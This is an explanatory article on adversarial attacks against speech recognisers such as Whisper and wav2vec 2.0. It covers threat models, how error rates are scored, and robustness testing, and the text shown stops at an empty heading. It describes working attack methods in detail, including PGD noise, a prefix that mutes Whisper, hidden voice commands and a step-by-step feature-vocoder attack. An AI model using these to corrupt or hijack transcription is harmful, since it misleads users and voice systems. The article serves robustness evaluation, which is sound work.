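# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition beyond added noise, and how to assess robustness to them

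## How speech recognition works, and how added noise misleads it

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by software called a speech recogniser. An adversarial example is audio constructed to make a recogniser transcribe it wrongly while people still hear the original words. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker remarks on never being more aware of a room's acoustics than when trying to enjoy a snack without sharing it. Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser from Alibaba, transcribed 24 of the 25 words correctly from the original recording. After the researchers added a specially computed noise, the transcript began "i remember we are going to coast beach in lantau", ended by mentioning a green map and a computer, and contained 22 errors measured against the 25 spoken words.

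The noise is audible, at about the level of a café or a street. In a listening test, 20 volunteers compared four recordings treated in this way (not necessarily including this one) with the originals, and rated how well the spoken content matched at 4.32 out of 5. Random noise causes far fewer errors, so loudness does not explain the failure. With random noise, the snack sentence had only one wrong word. Across 200 English recordings, Qwen3-ASR made 1.0 errors per hundred words without added noise, 1.7 with random noise slightly stronger than the computed noise, and 37.4 with the computed noise.

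### From samples to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the strength of the signal at an instant. Whisper, a family of openly available recognisers from OpenAI that much of the attack research uses, takes 16,000 samples per second. An "s" differs from an "o" in how its energy spreads over low and high frequencies, which a single sample can't show. The first stage therefore computes a short-time spectrum by cutting the audio into overlapping windows and measuring the energy at each frequency within each window. Whisper's windows last 25 milliseconds and start every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Whisper then pools the frequencies into 80 bands on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception (narrow bands for low sounds, wide ones for high), and takes logarithms.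 The result is a log-mel spectrogram, in effect a picture of the sound with time along one side and pitch along the other. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time, so each picture has 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

An encoder, the larger part of many recognisers, turns this picture into a sequence of vectors. Whisper's encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio. The encoder's Transformer layers let each vector draw on all the others, so it reflects both a sound and its context. All of these steps are differentiable, so anyone who has the model can compute how a tiny change to any of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio would alter the output. The attacks below depend on this.

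A decoder then produces the text, and here designs differ. One kind labels every frame. The model of Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, skips the spectrogram and computes a vector about every 20 milliseconds straight from the waveform. A final layer gives each frame a probability for every character and for an extra "blank" symbol. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method that trains this layer, reads a transcript off the frame labels by merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks. With a dash for the blank, CC-A-TT becomes CAT, and a doubled letter needs a blank between its two halves. Since many labellings collapse to the same text, the probability of a transcript p is a sum over all of them:

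P(p | x) = Σ over labellings π that collapse to p of Π over frames i of P(πᵢ | x)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. The design computes all frames at once and is fast. However, Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that it predicts each label independently of its neighbours, so it captures little about which words go together and often needs a separate language model.

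Whisper's decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It starts from markers for the language and the task. It then computes P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the audio and the text so far, adds a likely one, and repeats until the most likely token is an end marker. Using the text so far supplies the missing sense of language, but it also makes an early mistake part of the input to every later prediction. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Whisper transcribes a ten-word sentence about a woman roaming a park as a string of unrelated phrases, with "have fun watching people?" three times at the end.

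### Self-supervised features and vocoders

Baevski and colleagues trained most of their network without any transcripts. They hid about half of the time steps in each recording and had the network pick the true fragment of sound for each hidden step from among 100 decoys taken from the same recording. To do this well, the network needs vectors that capture which sounds plausibly follow which. After 53,000 hours of this training, the vectors evidently held most of the information needed for a transcript, because ten minutes of transcribed speech and a language model were then enough to bring the error rate down to 4.8% on the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook readings.

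Self-supervised features are frame-by-frame vectors of this sort. HuBERT, another network that produces them, learns slightly differently. The method groups the frames into clusters and trains the network to predict the clusters of masked frames, as *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022) describes. WavLM is a third, later network in the family.

A vocoder converts acoustic features back into a waveform. A log-mel spectrogram omits the signal's phase (how its component waves line up in time), so many waveforms fit the same spectrogram, and a vocoder is a network that has learned to produce a natural-sounding one. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, trained their vocoder on 100,000 LibriSpeech utterances. Other vocoders start from self-supervised features. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond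 Waveform Robustness*, change the features that WavLM produces before a vocoder called HiFi-GAN converts them to audio. This creates new audio with no separate noise track, which is the idea behind the feature-vocoder attack.

### Word and character error rate

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the alignment that needs the fewest changes, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the speaker says "please close the back door" and the recogniser outputs "so please close the bag". It has inserted "so", substituted "bag" for "back" and deleted "door", which gives 3/5, or 60%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, so "bag" for "back" counts as two errors, a wrong letter and a missing one. CER is the usual choice for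 Chinese, which does not put spaces between words.

Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. It was 250% for the sentence about the park. The formula also gives every word the same weight, regardless of how much the word affects the meaning.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) averages WER over several English test sets, and covered 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The best, Cohere Labs Transcribe, had a WER of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3. The best CTC system ranked 34th with 7.40%, but it transcribed 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, while Whisper transcribed 146. Newer systems increasingly use a large language model as the decoder. *ParaASR* (2026) describes one from July 2026 that outputs several tokens in most steps. Whisper is no longer the state of the art, but about a third of the open systems on the leaderboard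 still build on its encoder.

### Adding noise on purpose

Training a recogniser f means taking a recording x with its correct transcript y, computing a loss L that is large when f gives y a low probability, and adjusting the network's weights to shrink that loss. The classic attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the audio to make the loss grow. It adds a waveform perturbation δ, one small number per sample:

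maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Under this constraint, no sample may change by more than ε. Some researchers instead limit the total energy of δ and report the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), in decibels. At 40 dB, the noise has a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find δ. Despite the name it climbs here, because the attacker wants a higher loss. It repeats one update:

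δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇δ L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

The gradient ∇δ L gives the direction in which a small change to each sample would raise the loss. The update moves each sample by a step α in that direction, and clipping (the "projection") then limits the change to each sample to at most ε. An attack that lowers some quantity uses a minus sign in place of the plus. Zhang and colleagues produced the noise in the snack example this way, by reducing the similarity between the encoder vectors of the clean and altered speech, using several encoders at once.

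The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, while PGD takes several smaller steps, which should do more damage. Żelasko and colleagues found that PGD did do more damage on an older recogniser, DeepSpeech 2. With ε at 0.01, FGSM produced a WER of 78% and seven steps of PGD produced 98%. On a second recogniser, a Transformer, FGSM was the stronger attack, with a WER of 65% compared with 23% for PGD. When the researchers retrained the Transformer without label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a network from becoming overconfident, PGD was again stronger, with 59% compared with 22% for FGSM. A low error rate under one attack can therefore reflect a detail of training that hinders that attack, and the model may still be vulnerable to another.

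Two variants of PGD, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, recur in the literature. MI-FGSM steps along a decaying running total of past gradients, which steadies the direction. VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points. Both aim to find noise that also misleads models other than the one used to compute it, but they can do more harm than PGD on that original model too. In Liao and colleagues' tests on Whisper-small, the WER rose from 4.75% on clean speech to 61% under PGD, 78% under MI-FGSM and 79% under VMI-FGSM. Each attack ran for 50 steps, with its strength tuned separately subject to the same minimum audio quality.

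### A short history, 2018 to 2024

The first gradient attacks on recognisers, in 2017, could raise the error rate or steer the output towards phrases that sounded similar. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker could choose any phrase. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and made Mozilla's DeepSpeech output the chosen text exactly in every case. The noise peaked on average 31 dB below the speech, and each example took about an hour to compute. They could also make music transcribe as speech, and speech as silence.

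*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work that followed. Some groups worked on hiding the noise from listeners. Others, including Alzantot and colleagues (2018), replaced gradients with evolutionary search. In 2019, Neekhara and colleagues built a universal perturbation, a single noise that misleads the recogniser when added to many different recordings.

Whisper's large training set raised the question of whether more data would make speech recognition robust to adversarial noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper with PGD on 75 LibriSpeech sentences. The largest model's WER rose from 1.6% on clean speech to 34.1% under adversarial noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB. White noise did similar damage (32.6%) only at 0 dB, where it was as strong as the speech and had ten thousand times the energy of the adversarial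 noise. Whisper small withstood white noise far better than a Transformer of similar size trained only on LibriSpeech, but the two did about equally badly under PGD.

Raina and colleagues then exploited the token-by-token decoder by computing a 0.64-second burst of sound that, when played before any speech, makes the end marker the most probable first token. Whisper then stops before producing a word. With one such prefix per model, they made all eight models they tried output nothing for more than 97% of test recordings. The exceptions were mostly long recordings. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) found that shorter and quieter prefixes still worked on two small Whisper models, but a prefix computed on one never worked on the other.

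Nearly all of these results concern DeepSpeech or early Whisper models, and attackers who had a full copy of the network. The figures do not carry over to the recognisers of 2026, though researchers still measure newer attacks against PGD and related methods.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Carlini and Wagner's attack was targeted, meaning that it succeeds only if the recogniser outputs the attacker's chosen text. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong text, and researchers score it by WER or CER against what the speaker said. Raina and colleagues class muting as a targeted attack whose target is an empty transcript. To make the PGD update targeted, the attacker replaces y with the chosen text and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

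Untargeted attacks can harm anyone who relies on a transcript as a record, because they can erase what the speaker said. In the snack sentence, hardly a word survived. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because turning "sentence" into "sentense" gains an attacker little, which is fair for misspellings but not for losses this large. Untargeted attacks are also much easier than targeted ones, so a system that resists targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones. When Żelasko and colleagues passed targeted adversarial audio through their vocoder before recognition, the attacker's phrases vanished from the output almost entirely, but the WER against the true words was still 48% on one recogniser and 37% on the other. Most of the work discussed here concerns untargeted attacks.

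## Deciding what the attacker may change and know

The claim "this recogniser is robust to adversarial examples" can't be tested as it stands. A critic can always cause errors by burying the speech under loud static, and a defender can always reply that static doesn't count. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask every defender for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

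The capabilities come down to a perturbation set A(x), which contains every altered version of the recording x that the attacker may produce. Robustness then has a definition:

R = average over test recordings (x, y) of the maximum, over x′ in A(x), of L(f(x′), y)

L can be the training loss or the number of word errors. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a real recogniser, so testers run attacks, each of which gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Enlarging A(x) can raise R but not lower it, so a good score on a small set does not guarantee a good score on a larger one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models for the same reason.

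### Four choices in the design of an attack

Labels such as "waveform attack" and "feature attack" run together four decisions:

- the search space, meaning the numbers that the algorithm adjusts
- the space in which the budget limits the change
- the point at which the attacker measures the loss, such as the transcript or the encoder's vectors
- the route from the adjusted numbers to sound

Ordinary PGD adjusts the audio samples, limits how far they change, measures the loss on the transcript and adds the resulting noise to the recording. Zhang and colleagues made the noise that ruined the snack sentence in the same way, except that they measured the loss on encoder vectors. Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack measures the loss on the transcript, as PGD does, but it adjusts WavLM features, limits how far those change, and generates the sound with a vocoder.

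Changing where the loss is computed doesn't change the perturbation set, only which member of it the search finds. Changing any of the other three can change the set. An attack on encoder vectors with a limit on the samples therefore tests the same claim as PGD with that limit, even if its title uses the word "representations". Liao and colleagues' attack tests a different claim.

### Where limits on samples work, and where they fail

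Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use a limit that suits added noise. They require an SNR of at least 27 dB and enforce it sample by sample:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ √(P / 10^2.7)

P is the mean power of the recording, the square of its root-mean-square (RMS) level. Samples usually range from −1 to 1, and an RMS level of 0.1 gives P = 0.01. No sample may then change by more than about 0.0045, or 1/22 of the RMS level. This limit keeps the noise at or below 1/501 of the speech's power, which is 27 dB quieter than the speech. The altered recording is the original plus quiet noise, so it is reasonable to assume that people still hear the same words.

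The assumption is imperfect even here. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) points out that per-sample limits are a poor measure of audibility, because the ear responds to energy and speech can mask a fairly large change, whereas a pause has no speech to mask it.

For resynthesised speech, such limits break down altogether. The simplest demonstration is to flip the sign of every sample, so that x′ = −x. The loudspeaker pulls where it would have pushed, and listeners hear no difference. Whisper doesn't register one either, because a mel spectrogram keeps only the magnitude of each frequency component, and the flip leaves magnitudes alone. The "noise", however, is x′ − x = −2x, twice as large as the speech:

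SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖2x‖₂) ≈ −6 dB

At an RMS level of 0.1, the change has an RMS level of 0.2, about 45 times the limit above.

A sign flip shifts the phase of every component by 180 degrees. Vocoders also shift phases, though less uniformly, because they have to generate any phase information the features omit. If a vocoder reproduced the strength of every component exactly but shifted each phase by an angle φ, the SNR would be −20 log₁₀(2 sin(φ/2)). It would exceed 27 dB only if φ were less than about 2.6 degrees. For a 1,000-hertz tone, that is a delay of 7 microseconds, a ninth of the interval between samples at Whisper's sampling rate. With completely random phases, the SNR would average about −3 dB.

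Clean speech that has passed through an encoder and a vocoder (the resynthesis control) will therefore usually violate a 27 dB limit even without an attack. Loosening the limit to −6 dB would allow this speech, but it would also allow noise with four times the energy of the speech. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise with only as much energy as the speech did heavy damage to Whisper. No limit on the waveform difference can allow harmless resynthesis and also exclude noise that drowns out the words.

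Comparing spectrograms without phase isn't safe either. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, exploited the fact that many different recordings have similar feature vectors. They made audio that people could not understand but that recognisers accepted as commands, in one variant by scrambling the phase. Liao and colleagues instead limit how much the features may change, with a budget they call ρ. Such a limit doesn't guarantee that a listener can still understand the words, which only listening tests can establish.

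### Hidden commands, 2015 and 2016

Attacking through features predates neural vocoders. Most recognisers of the mid-2010s worked from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compress each column of a log-mel spectrogram into a few numbers (13 in one system) with a cosine transform. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) computed the MFCCs of a spoken command and then inverted them to get audio. Many sounds share the same coefficients, so the inversion had to fill in the missing detail with noise. The attacker tuned four settings (window length, step between windows, number of frequency bands and number of coefficients) to produce audio that a recogniser accepted as the command but people struggled to understand.

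This is the reverse of an adversarial example as defined here, because the machine recognizes words that the listener can't make out. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on two smartphones, with background noise. The phones accepted the mangled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 36 of 40 for the normal version, while the share of listeners' transcriptions that captured the meaning fell from 89% to 22%. The mangled "Call 911" didn't hide the command, as 94% of transcriptions were right, more than for the normal recording. The researchers had judged it unintelligible even though they knew what it said, which shows how badly an attacker can misjudge what others will hear.

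They also built a stronger attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose internals they knew. It adjusted waveform samples by gradient descent to reduce the distance between the audio's MFCCs and a target sequence, so the gradient ran only through the MFCC computation. To make the result harder for people to understand, the attack gave each speech sound about four frames instead of the usual dozen or so. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 playings through a loudspeaker, while only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners captured the meaning of a command. Producing the command took 32 hours. In terms of the four choices, this attack searched the waveform and measured its loss on features. It did not limit the distance from any original recording and required only that people should not understand the audio.

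It is hard to establish that listeners do not understand the audio. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that people cannot explicitly report much of what they perceive, so comparisons based on listeners' reports may misjudge how much human and machine hearing overlap.

When *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated the original attack on five models and products, none recognised the mangled wake-up phrases. Phase-scrambled speech also failed on every model. The underlying weakness remains, because features still leave out part of the sound. Vaidya and colleagues preserved the features and let the rest of the sound degrade, whereas a feature-vocoder attack changes the features and uses the vocoder to make the rest sound natural.

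### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Research on images supplied the other half of the idea, which is to drop the distance limit and require only that people recognise the content. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic input on which the classifier and a human judge disagree, whether or not it resembles an existing image. To find such examples, they trained a generator that turns a vector of random numbers into an image, such as a handwritten 3, and then searched for vectors whose images the classifier would misread.

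Song and colleagues aimed this attack at a digit classifier with a mathematical certificate that changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on no more than 5.8% of images. They generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit, and human workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The two percentages are not comparable, because the 5.8% limit applies to altered versions of existing images, while the 88.8% is a share of generated images that the classifier had already misclassified. Song and colleagues say explicitly that they did not break the defence, because the certificate did not cover newly generated digits.

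The same reading applies to speech. If a developer claims robustness at 27 dB and a feature-vocoder attack succeeds, the claim still holds, but it covers less than a user might have thought. Waveform tests are still useful because Carlini and colleagues (2019) expect a model that fails under small-norm perturbations to also fail under more realistic threat models.

A fully unrestricted set, however, is of little use for grading recognisers, because it includes every ordinary recording that a recogniser transcribes wrongly. Any system with a WER above zero therefore fails. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that avoided this problem by using a very easy task, telling birds from bicycles. Models could abstain, and an attack counted only if human judges agreed unanimously on the answer. Continuous speech offers no such easy task, so a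 practical test needs a set that allows more than tiny changes but not every possible recording.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, offer a scale for locating it:

- indistinguishable: people can't tell the altered input from the original
- content-preserving: people may notice the change, but the particular content survives
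- non-suspicious: any input will do if it seems real
- content-constrained: any input of the right general kind
- unconstrained

Which category an attack falls into depends on who is listening. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the content-preserving case with someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to evade automatic detection. The viewers notice the cropping but don't mind. Calls disguised from an eavesdropper's recogniser are similar, since the person at the other end only has to understand the conversation. Adversarial examples for speech, as defined here, must be content-preserving. Requiring them to be indistinguishable from the original would exclude attacks that matter, and accepting anything non-suspicious would let the attacker replace the words.

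### What the attacker knows

The usual terms are "white-box" and "black-box", but "black-box" has no settled meaning, so it is clearer to state what the attacker knows and has access to. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as one who has minimal or no knowledge and may be able to query the model. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, the black-box attacker could submit audio and read the transcripts. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, use the term for an attacker with no information about the system. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, let the black-box attacker know the task, such as transcribing English, and call an attacker who doesn't know even the task "no-box". Their example of a no-box attacker is a caller whose conversations are transcribed by an unseen surveillance system.

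An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Robustness to this attacker implies robustness to less informed ones, as Carlini and colleagues (2019) note, but the reverse doesn't hold. A full-access test supports this conclusion only if the attack is competent. If a less informed attack does more damage within the same perturbation set, the full-access attack has searched the set badly.

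A query-only attacker can only send audio to the recogniser and see the output. The threat model should specify the number of queries, which ranges from 10 to 1,500 among attacks in the 2020 review by Abdullah and colleagues. It should also specify whether the output includes probabilities, because these can show that an edit to the audio is helping before any word in the transcript changes.

Other attackers never query the target and instead compute the audio on a surrogate model. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, assume this for a privacy tool, since someone hiding a conversation from an eavesdropper can't query the eavesdropper's recogniser. The attack's success then depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Nafez and colleagues studied private models that organisations had fine-tuned from a public recogniser. Noise computed on the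 public model alone raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. One set of results can also mix levels of attacker knowledge. Liao and colleagues' 75% WER on undefended Whisper-small assumes full access, because Whisper-small was also their surrogate, but their 40% on a HuBERT recogniser was achieved without queries.

The best-informed attacker who makes no queries also knows the defence. In Nafez and colleagues' version, this attacker knows the training procedure and the public starting model, but not the private weights or data, and applies the same procedure to other data to build a surrogate closer to the target. Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue that the only reasonable assumption is that the attacker knows the defence, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. A defender may keep secrets that are easy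 to replace and impossible to extract through queries, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each recording, but may not rely on keeping a filter unpublished.

The attacker's knowledge of the speech also matters. PGD needs the whole recording before it starts, so it can't disturb a live conversation. Xie and colleagues' attacker hears only the first few seconds and uses a language model to predict what comes next. At 20 dB, this attack raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from 2% to 36%.

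### A template for stating the threat model

The entries below describe Nafez and colleagues' basic attack on fine-tuned recognisers and Liao and colleagues' attack on models other than the surrogate.

| | Waveform attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong transcript | Any wrong transcript |
| Search space | Waveform samples | WavLM features, frame by frame |
| Limit | SNR of at least 27 dB, enforced on each sample | Size of the feature change relative to the features, at most ρ |
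| Loss | Correct transcript, on the public base model | Correct transcript, on Whisper-small, plus a penalty for unnatural sound |
| Route to sound | Added to the recording | HiFi-GAN vocoder |
| Why people should hear the same words | The noise is quiet | Needs a separate check with listeners |
| Access to the target | None, no queries | None, no queries |
| Knowledge of the defence | None (a stronger version knows the training procedure) | None used |
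| Knowledge of the speech | Whole recording and correct transcript | Whole recording and correct transcript |
| Delivery | Digital file | Digital file |

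## The feature-vocoder attack, step by step

Liao and colleagues' attack uses three networks. The encoder E is WavLM-Large, the vocoder V is HiFi-GAN, and the surrogate model, whose errors steer the search, is Whisper-small. The attacker leaves the weights of all three networks as they are. If q = E(x) stands for the features of the recording x, and δ for the perturbation, the adversarial audio is

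x′ = V(q + δ)

The encoder runs only once, to produce q. From then on the search changes nothing but δ.

### From features back to sound

WavLM-Large produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A ten-second recording becomes 500 vectors, so δ has 512,000 entries, while the recording has only 160,000 samples. The attack therefore has more numbers to adjust than PGD. Changing one feature vector alters how the vocoder renders a short stretch of speech, including its pitch and vowel quality, whereas changing one audio sample, as PGD does, alters the sound at a single instant.

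Research on voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, shows how much the features control. *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2023) replaced each WavLM-Large vector with the average of the four most similar vectors from another speaker, and the vocoder then produced the same words in that speaker's voice. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) achieved comparable results by multiplying every vector by one fixed matrix. Adding the same constant vector to every frame changed the voice considerably but did not make it resemble the intended speaker. Whisper-small's WER on the altered speech was still only 5.0%, compared with 4.1% for real speech. The words occupy few of the 1,024 dimensions, since the CER stayed below 4% when *LinearVC* passed the features through just 16 dimensions shared by all speakers.

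The HiFi-GAN vocoder normally takes a mel spectrogram as input, but Baas and colleagues modified it to accept WavLM vectors and trained it on LibriSpeech. During training, other networks learn to distinguish generated audio from real audio, while the vocoder learns to produce audio that they classify as real and that matches the spectrogram of the original. This makes the vocoder strongly tend to produce speech-like sound, even from features that no real recording would yield. However, when Baas and colleagues used sequences of vectors taken from different moments, inconsistencies between neighbouring frames caused audible artefacts and made the speech less intelligible.

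The results also depend on which layer of the encoder supplies the features. Baas and colleagues settled on layer 6 of WavLM-Large. They had tried layers 22 and 24, which hold more information about the words, but got worse pitch and loudness. In *OLIVE*, El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss (2026) trained a separate vocoder for each of several depths of a smaller model, WavLM Base. The average pitch error rose from 14 hertz with features taken before the first Transformer layer to 26 hertz with features from the fifth. Anyone who repeats the attack should therefore report the layer as well as the names of the networks.

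### The budget

The perturbation may be at most a fixed fraction ρ of the size of the features:

‖δ‖ / ‖q‖ ≤ ρ, with ρ = 0.1

Suppose there were only two features, q = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the budget allows a δ of length up to 0.5. The attacker could add (0.3, 0.4), which stretches q by a tenth, or (0.4, −0.3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to q and so turns it slightly. Adding (0.4, 0.4) would exceed the budget, because its length is 0.57.

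Expressed like an SNR, a tenth would be 20 dB. Whether that is small depends on how far the features lie from zero. A tenth of room temperature is about 2 degrees on the Celsius scale but 29 degrees on the Kelvin scale, because zero is much lower on the Kelvin scale. Speech features resemble the Kelvin case. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) compared the average vectors of different speech sounds and speakers in several self-supervised models and found them bunched together away from the origin, so much of each vector's length is an offset that all sounds share. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found a related distortion in wav2vec 2.0, where a few "rogue" dimensions have far larger values than the rest.

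If WavLM-Large has the same geometry, the offset and the rogue dimensions inflate ‖q‖, which gives the attacker a larger budget for changing the dimensions that distinguish speech sounds. In the two-feature example, one vowel might lie at (3, 4) and another at (3.3, 4.4). The distance between them is exactly 0.5, so the budget would let the attacker turn the first vowel into the second. Conversely, the voice-conversion results suggest that a change can be large enough to alter the speaker's voice and still leave the words intact. Reporting ρ therefore lets others repeat the attack, but ρ is a poor guide to how different the audio will sound. To interpret it, a tester would want to know the typical distance between the feature vectors of different speech sounds.

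A replication also has to state what the two norms cover. If they cover a whole utterance, the attack can leave most frames unchanged and change a few by much more than a tenth. A separate limit on each frame would prevent this.

### What the search tries to increase

The main term in the objective is Whisper's ordinary training loss on the correct transcript y:

L(x′, y) = −Σₘ log P(yₘ | x′, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

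If Whisper gives a correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to this sum. If the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6. Raising L makes the correct words less probable without specifying any others, so the attack is untargeted. Each term is calculated as if Whisper had written all the earlier tokens correctly. In real use, one induced error can lead to more, so the WER may rise further than the loss alone suggests.

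Left to itself, this term could produce audio that is hard to transcribe because it is badly damaged. Liao and colleagues therefore subtract a perceptual penalty P, multiplied by a weight λ:

maximise L(V(q + δ), y) − λ · P, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖q‖

P has two parts. One penalises jitter, or abrupt changes between frames, like those that caused artefacts in voice conversion. The other penalises energy above 6,000 hertz, where artefacts would sound like hiss. This is the top quarter of the frequency range, since audio at 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz.

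The attack measures both quantities relative to the clean speech because normal speech contains plenty of both. A "t" is an abrupt change, and an "s" has much of its energy at high frequencies. An absolute penalty would favor blurring the consonants, which would damage the speech in another way.

### One step of the search

Each step starts with a forward pass. The vocoder turns q + δ into audio, from which Whisper computes the probabilities that make up L. A backward pass then works out how L would respond to a small change in each sample of the audio. PGD uses this gradient directly and changes the samples. The feature-vocoder attack carries it one stage further back, through the vocoder:

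∇δ L = Jᵀ ∇x′ L

J is a table of derivatives showing how much each audio sample changes when each feature changes. Multiplying by its transpose adds up, for each feature, the effects that all the samples it influences have on the loss.

A made-up vocoder with two features and two samples shows the arithmetic. Let the first sample be 0.1q₁ − 0.05q₂ and the second 0.1q₂, so that q = (3, 4) gives the audio (0.1, 0.4). Suppose the backward pass through the recogniser gives the gradient (2, −1), so the loss grows when the first sample rises or the second falls. The first feature affects only the first sample, so its derivative is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The second feature affects both samples, so its derivative is −0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.2.

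With a step size of 1, δ becomes (0.2, −0.2) and the audio becomes (0.13, 0.38). The loss rises by about 2 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.08. The length of δ is 0.28, within the allowed 0.5. If the next step had the same gradient, δ would reach (0.4, −0.4), with a length of 0.57. The attack would then usually shrink δ to a length of 0.5, which gives (0.35, −0.35). In the full attack, each step also includes the gradient of the penalty, multiplied by λ, and the search recomputes everything at the new position.

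An attack can fail even when the attacker can compute gradients through the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues attacked a recogniser jointly with the WaveGAN vocoder that protected it, but the output still had a high error rate against the attacker's target phrases. Their task was harder than that of Liao and colleagues because the attacker could alter only the recording that went into the defence and needed a particular phrase to come out. Liao and colleagues change the vocoder's input directly and accept any wrong transcript.

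### Results on undefended Whisper-small

Liao and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps on each of 999 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set. Whisper-small's WER rose from 4.75% on the original recordings to 75.43%. The attack took roughly 10 seconds per recording on a single graphics processor and about 2.8 hours for the whole set, so it is fast enough to include in a routine test.

Two older methods raised the same model's WER further, VMI-FGSM to 78.84% and the muting prefix of Raina and colleagues to 99.52%. The fact that the muting prefix scored higher reflects a different kind of failure. Every spoken word counts as a deletion in an empty transcript, which gives a WER of exactly 100%. A reader can see that an empty transcript is wrong, but may not notice plausible text that is incorrect.

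The feature-vocoder attack is therefore not the strongest available when the attacker has full access to the model. It is still worth including in an assessment because it covers perturbations that the other attacks don't reach. Liao and colleagues also report that it clearly outperforms those attacks on other recognisers and against several defences.

The comparison also depends on how each attack was tuned. Noise added to samples, a prefix and a change of features can't be measured in the same unit, so Liao and colleagues set the same minimum audio quality for all of them. For each attack, they tried a grid of settings on separate validation recordings, discarded those where any of three predicted quality scores fell below 2.5 out of 5, and kept the remaining setting with the highest error rate on Whisper-small. This is a reasonable solution, and they publish the grids, so readers can check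 how thoroughly each attack was tuned.

The grids do not consistently favour either side. For PGD, the chosen limit of 0.02 per sample was the largest in the grid, and PGD's quality scores were still well above the floor, so a larger limit might have raised its result above 61%. However, 0.02 is already generous. For a recording with an RMS level of 0.1, it allows noise only 14 dB below the speech, far louder than the 27 dB limit of Nafez and colleagues allows. For their own attack, Liao and colleagues tuned ρ and λ but list no search over the step size, which they did tune for PGD. The feature-vocoder attack may therefore also improve with more tuning, and the three-point gap between it and VMI-FGSM is too small to rank the two methods.

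### What the sweeps and ablations show

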